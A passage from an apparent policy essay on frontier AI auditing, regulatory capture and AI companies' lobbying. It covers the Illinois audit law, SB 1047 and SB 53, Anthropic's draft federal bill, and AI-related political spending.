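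A California bill, SB 813, took a similar approach. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues do not take a side on such legal protection in general, but they warn against giving companies broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified people. A developer with such protection would have a strong reason to defend the audits that supplied it.

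Hadfield and Clark's plan deals more directly with useless oversight than *Frontier AI Auditing* does, because a private regulator that failed to deliver the required outcome could lose its licence. This should work for common problems that a government can count, such as fraudulent bank payments, but it works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1% a year without a regulator and 0.5% with one. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 90% without the regulator and 95% with it. A decade of safety would therefore be almost no evidence that the regulator had helped, and a useless regulator could take credit for it.

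*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit systems in industries such as aviation, telecommunications and finance to work out when governments should run audits themselves. Public bodies tended to be more involved when information was sensitive, claims were expensive to check, risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, or the industry had few companies. Officials help to design aircraft audits, collect the evidence and judge it, whereas private auditors do most of the work on radio devices and officials check only the auditors.

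Frontier AI meets most of the conditions for heavy public involvement. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit management and security under public oversight. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

Public inspectors do not need a developer to rehire them, so they should be harder to influence than private auditors. But they too earn their living from the programme, as Tullock observed of officials in general. They are probably less able to defend it than a prosperous audit industry would be. For example, the government's chemical security programme expired even though its inspectors had a union.

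Stein and colleagues studied nine cases to see who performs audits and under what conditions. They did not measure whether the audits worked, so the cases cannot show whether public or private auditors are quicker to give up a pointless audit.

### Who would end a useless audit?

For now, the best protection against a lobby of AI auditors is the power of the developers they audit. By Olson's logic, the few beneficiaries of a rule usually have an advantage over the many people who each pay a little for it. But a handful of very rich companies pay for these audits, and the auditors are mostly small organisations that need those companies' goodwill. If the developers all wanted to abolish the audits, METR and Apollo could hardly stop them. Accounting firms have much more money than these auditors and have still lost most of their fights over exemptions from section 404(b).

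But developers might prefer to keep an audit that had stopped being useful. The fee is trivial to them, and Cooley notes that an audit can reassure customers and investors and reduce the risk of an official inquiry. It also warns that a candid report can become a "roadmap" for regulators by exposing a company's faults. An audit that found nothing would reassure customers and investors without that risk. The auditors, their clients and any advocates who still believed in the audits could then all support useless audits, and the rules on shareholdings and waiting periods would not prevent this.

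The eight main recommendations in *Frontier AI Auditing* include no expiry date and no test for when audits should end. The paper calls for researchers to check whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Those checks would expose careless work, but auditors can also agree on findings that have no bearing on safety.

From January 2029, the Illinois state agency must send lawmakers a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the law. The report gives lawmakers an occasion to ask whether the audits are helping, but the agency does not have to assess this. Nor is the agency disinterested, because developers' fees help pay for the scheme it runs. By the first report, the developers will have been through at most one round of audits.

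The agency will be able to see how many serious deviations auditors found and what the auditors recommended. It could also ask which problems the developers then fixed. If auditors found very little, the companies might be behaving well or the auditors might be missing things. To help tell which, a few people at a developer could plant a harmless gap in its controls and see whether the auditor reported it. This test would be similar to the mock orders planned for DNA suppliers.

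## AI developers and safety advocates: is there an alliance?

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois law that will make them pay for yearly audits. Companies seldom ask for rules they will have to follow. Several prominent investors believe AI developers do so because the rules will hurt smaller competitors more, and that safety advocates give the developers a respectable reason for asking.

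### The accusation

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) applied Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" label to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI could cause a disaster. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source models. He suspected that many apparent Baptists were also bootleggers, because AI safety researchers are paid to be pessimistic. He also thought the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. As an example, he wrote that reformers wanted to break up the biggest banks after the 2008 financial crisis, but those banks grew much larger under the law that passed.

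Andreessen was criticizing a position that OpenAI had actually taken. Three weeks earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes OpenAI as openly advocating licensing at the time.

Andreessen's banking example is weaker. The banks might have grown without the Dodd-Frank Act, which also exempted small companies from section 404(b). Yandle's bootleggers need not be the "cynical operators" Andreessen described. Andreessen also has a stake, since his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in the kind of start-up he thinks regulation would burden.

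In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was chiefly to blame for state laws that damaged start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He repeated the claim in August 2026. In Fortune's account (2026), the alleged strategy was to frighten the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet.

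The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a more careful version of the argument, in which nobody has to lie. Sincere advocates persuade officials that AI is dangerous. The officials know little about the technology and depend on the companies for expertise, so the companies can shape the rules. Fierce competition gives them a motive to do so. The lead has passed between five or six companies, another ten are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. The institute adds that a company may also help write a mild law because it fears a harsh one.

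### The replies

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The company's better answer is that California's SB 53, which it endorsed in 2025, makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but spares smaller ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that this distinction mattered to him: "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition."

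Anthropic also pointed out that SB 53 would formalise practices that it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already followed. Anthropic could therefore endorse the law, probably without having to change much, but could expect little advantage from it over those three rivals.

Safety advocates have responded mainly by asking for rules that the companies would not write for themselves. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies". They also asked Congress to leave states free to go further.

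### What the companies did

Public endorsements are easy to collect, so it helps to compare them with attempts to stop or soften the same rules. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut the models down. Pre-emption is when a federal law overrides state laws.

| Rule | For it | Against it, or for a weaker version |
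|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024, vetoed) | Anthropic, guardedly, once lawmakers had amended it | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it; Anthropic had asked for amendments |
| SB 53, California (2025, law) | Anthropic; Meta, after it became law | OpenAI asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead; Andreessen Horowitz objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI |
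| RAISE Act, New York (2025, law) | OpenAI and Anthropic, after the governor had negotiated changes | Andreessen Horowitz's founders and OpenAI's president funded a network that later campaigned against a co-author |
| Federal pre-emption | OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz; Anthropic, in a 2026 draft bill | Anthropic opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, federal (2026) | OpenAI, in September | Anthropic circulated a weaker draft of its own |
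| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act, federal (December 2026) | Too new to judge | Too new to judge |

Google and Meta appear less often partly because they can leave state bills to trade associations. Both belong to NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed the Illinois law.

Anthropic's record on SB 1047 shows that a developer can support a bill and also soften it. Amodei told KQED that there was "a good idea at the heart of it" but that precise tests would quickly become out of date. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. It also took part in the Illinois negotiations that delayed the first audits. Both the changes and the delay may have been reasonable, since a bad test can waste money without making anyone safer.

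CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would make outside reviews compulsory. But the bill as it then stood would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, something OpenAI had wanted for more than a year.

Many advocates wanted the reviews without the pre-emption of state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI also praised that draft's focus on catastrophic risk and opposed its pre-emption, ArcaMax reported. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the sponsor's revised version, like the two newer federal proposals, would leave stronger state laws in place. If OpenAI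 supports the revised bill as warmly as it did the original, this will suggest it wanted the reviews for their own sake.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The best evidence on Anthropic is a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to a few congressional offices and that Politico obtained in October 2026. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. It would also replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois (Hashim, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026).

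To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer and its users. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable, imminent, and large enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

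Three months earlier, Anthropic (2026) had said publicly that governments should "have a way to slow or block" models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. The draft includes only a narrow way to do this.

The bill angered advocates. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. A member of AVERI objected that a law that overrides state law should at least be able to change with the technology.

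Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into bill text and did not include everything it wanted Congress to pass (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino admitted that the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it. Hashim, who wrote the harshest of these accounts, still thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on the risks of automated AI research.

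The draft directly contradicts Sacks's theory, since a company that wanted rules too strict for anyone else to meet would hardly propose self-certified evaluators and a high bar for government action. It fits the R Street Institute's account of a defensive motive much better. The federal government had recently imposed export controls on Anthropic, and Mowshowitz thought the company was more worried about enforcement against itself than about the government being unable to enforce rules on everyone.

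### Money on both sides

The industry has spent heavily on elections, and much of the money has gone to opposing camps. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

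Estimates of AI-related political spending differ because they count different things. Stan puts spending by AI super PACs in the 2026 midterms at $79 million, across 68 House and Senate seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given to political groups by September, including non-profits that need not disclose their donors. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) shows that the often-quoted figure of $250 million includes $170 million spent by the cryptocurrency industry.

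Leading the Future began with about $100 million in August 2025 and had just over $20 million left after the election. Public First Action, the non-profit behind the rival network, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, bringing its total contribution to $40 million.

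Anthropic forbids the group from spending this money on elections, but a group with $40 million for public education can save more of its other donors' money for campaigns. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei has also given the network $1 million of his own.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted regulation. After the primaries, the AI networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races, and Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly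 not working.

Anthropic's gifts are the clearest case here of a pairing that Yandle and Smith described, in which a company openly supports advocacy groups. The gifts do not show that the industry as a whole supports the advocates, since Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman funded the other side. Brockman's donations were personal, so they are not proof of OpenAI's policy, but they fit poorly with the company's endorsements of audits.

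### What size thresholds do to competition

A costly rule benefits an established firm if the price it can charge rises by more than its own costs. The state laws that Anthropic has supported (SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law) are unlikely to have this effect because they put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The federal draft of June 2026 used the same threshold.

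Suppose such a law costs each large developer $10 million a year. A start-up below the threshold pays nothing and can keep its prices the same. If the large developers raise theirs, they risk losing customers, so they will probably have to absorb the cost. Small rivals end up slightly better off, the opposite of what Andreessen and Sacks feared. The R Street Institute does not discuss such exemptions in its analysis.

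A company that has just crossed the threshold would pay a larger share of its revenue than a giant would, but hardly enough to drive it out of the market, as with the Illinois audits. State laws can still burden start-ups, since a growing company would have to deal with different rules in 50 states and investors may worry that lawmakers will lower the threshold later.

A safety law could also give one large developer an advantage over another. If, hypothetically, one already spends $50 million a year on safety tests and an equally large rival spends $10 million, a law requiring $50 million would add $40 million to the rival's yearly costs and nothing to the first developer's. The same reasoning applies to any developer that adopted safety measures before its rivals, and to DNA suppliers that already screen orders.

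Exempting small companies makes regulation less safe, because a developer that gives away a powerful model may have almost no revenue, yet the model could be as dangerous as one from a company worth billions. A threshold based on computing power would cover such a model, but *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) criticises these thresholds as arbitrary because they measure computation and not risk. A cautious regulator may therefore most want to narrow the exemption that best answers the accusation of capture.

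### Licensing and open-weight models

Licensing before release could favour incumbents much more. If approval takes three months, an established developer can keep selling its existing model while it waits, but a new company with no product and running costs of $30 million a month spends $90 million before it can earn anything. Delay was also a bigger burden than fees and tests in the study of engineered crops in the Philippines.

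Beier and MacCarthy want every frontier model to need a licence based on an independent audit. To limit delay, they would treat an application as approved after a set time. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensing only frontier models would spare most start-ups, but not a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders.

Something close to licensing already exists. In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both got the government's go-ahead before widely releasing their most powerful models, after negotiations with several agencies and threats of export controls, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. The administration calls the arrangement voluntary and denies that it approved OpenAI's release. Altman called the process "very productive". Anthropic had less reason to like it, since the government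 had imposed export controls on it. The burden has fallen first on incumbents, although other developers are due to face the same process.

Duties on open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, would probably do the most to protect incumbents. A company that runs its model on its own computers can switch it off or stop a dangerous user, but one that has published the weights cannot. This was one of Meta's and Andreessen Horowitz's main objections to SB 1047, although lawmakers eventually limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled.

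The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If that covered copies running on strangers' computers, publishing weights might become too risky for any company with much to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic could gain from such a rule because they earn most of their money from models whose weights they don't publish. The rule would also have a good safety rationale, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. If the two companies supported it, their motives would therefore be unclear, but their support would fit Andreessen's theory better than their support for SB 53 does.

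### Capture in the other direction

Researchers who study capture in AI policy mostly worry that companies will be regulated too little. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen said companies could get what they want through agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions politicians consider. Because the interviews collected expert opinions, they cannot show how often companies succeed.

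Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use safety language and safety research to avoid binding law. A company can publish tests of its own models, commit to acting on bad results, and present this as a responsible alternative to legislation. It then becomes the authority on how to measure the danger. In 2023 OpenAI stressed that such tests were immature and suggested that the government help develop them. In 2024 Anthropic cited the same immaturity as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

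Yew and Judge analyse what the companies said and what legal effects their methods could have. This does not establish that any law would have been stronger without them, and Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or the companies insincere. The argument about immature tests may also be correct, at least for a while.

As a remedy for capture, the R Street Institute wants private bodies to set competing standards for AI in place of public regulation, with insurers and customers punishing the bad ones. But in Yew and Judge's view, companies are trying to get voluntary standards under industry control.

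Andreessen and Sacks's account predicts that large developers will ask for stricter tests, lower thresholds or limits on open models, while Yew and Judge's predicts that they will ask for flexibility, delay and private standards. OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with other governments' rules, and Anthropic wanted a less prescriptive SB 1047 and drafted a federal bill with self-certified evaluators. These requests fit Yew and Judge's account much better. The main exception is OpenAI's 2023 call for licensing.

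### Which companies fit the bootlegger's role?

OpenAI best fitted the bootlegger role in 2023, when it called for AI models to be licensed. It was then the market leader and could have afforded a licence more easily than most challengers. But it wanted to exempt less capable models, Congress passed no licensing law, and the company has since publicly supported audits and a single federal framework.

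OpenAI and Anthropic both stand to gain from a mild national law that pre-empts stricter state ones, much as the chemical companies preferred one familiar federal programme to a patchwork. They are poor examples of Yandle's theory on this issue, because most prominent safety advocates oppose them. Those advocates have accepted the companies as partners on some bills and attacked them on others.

Anthropic comes closest to a lasting alliance with advocates, through its gifts to Public First Action and its support for SB 53 and the Illinois law. But the rules don't bring it a large profit. It has to pay for compliance while its smaller rivals do not, and its biggest rivals already do much of what SB 53 requires. It may gain customers' trust or some protection from harsher laws, but neither benefit depends on driving competitors out of the market.

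Google and Meta have mostly behaved like ordinary companies that bear compliance costs and would prefer fewer duties. Andreessen Horowitz would profit from fewer rules, so it cannot be a bootlegger for rules it opposes, but its financial interest deserves as much notice as Anthropic's. The developers also do not act as a bloc. Anthropic is at odds with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

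The AI executives and the advocates have agreed most easily on DNA screening, which other companies would pay for.
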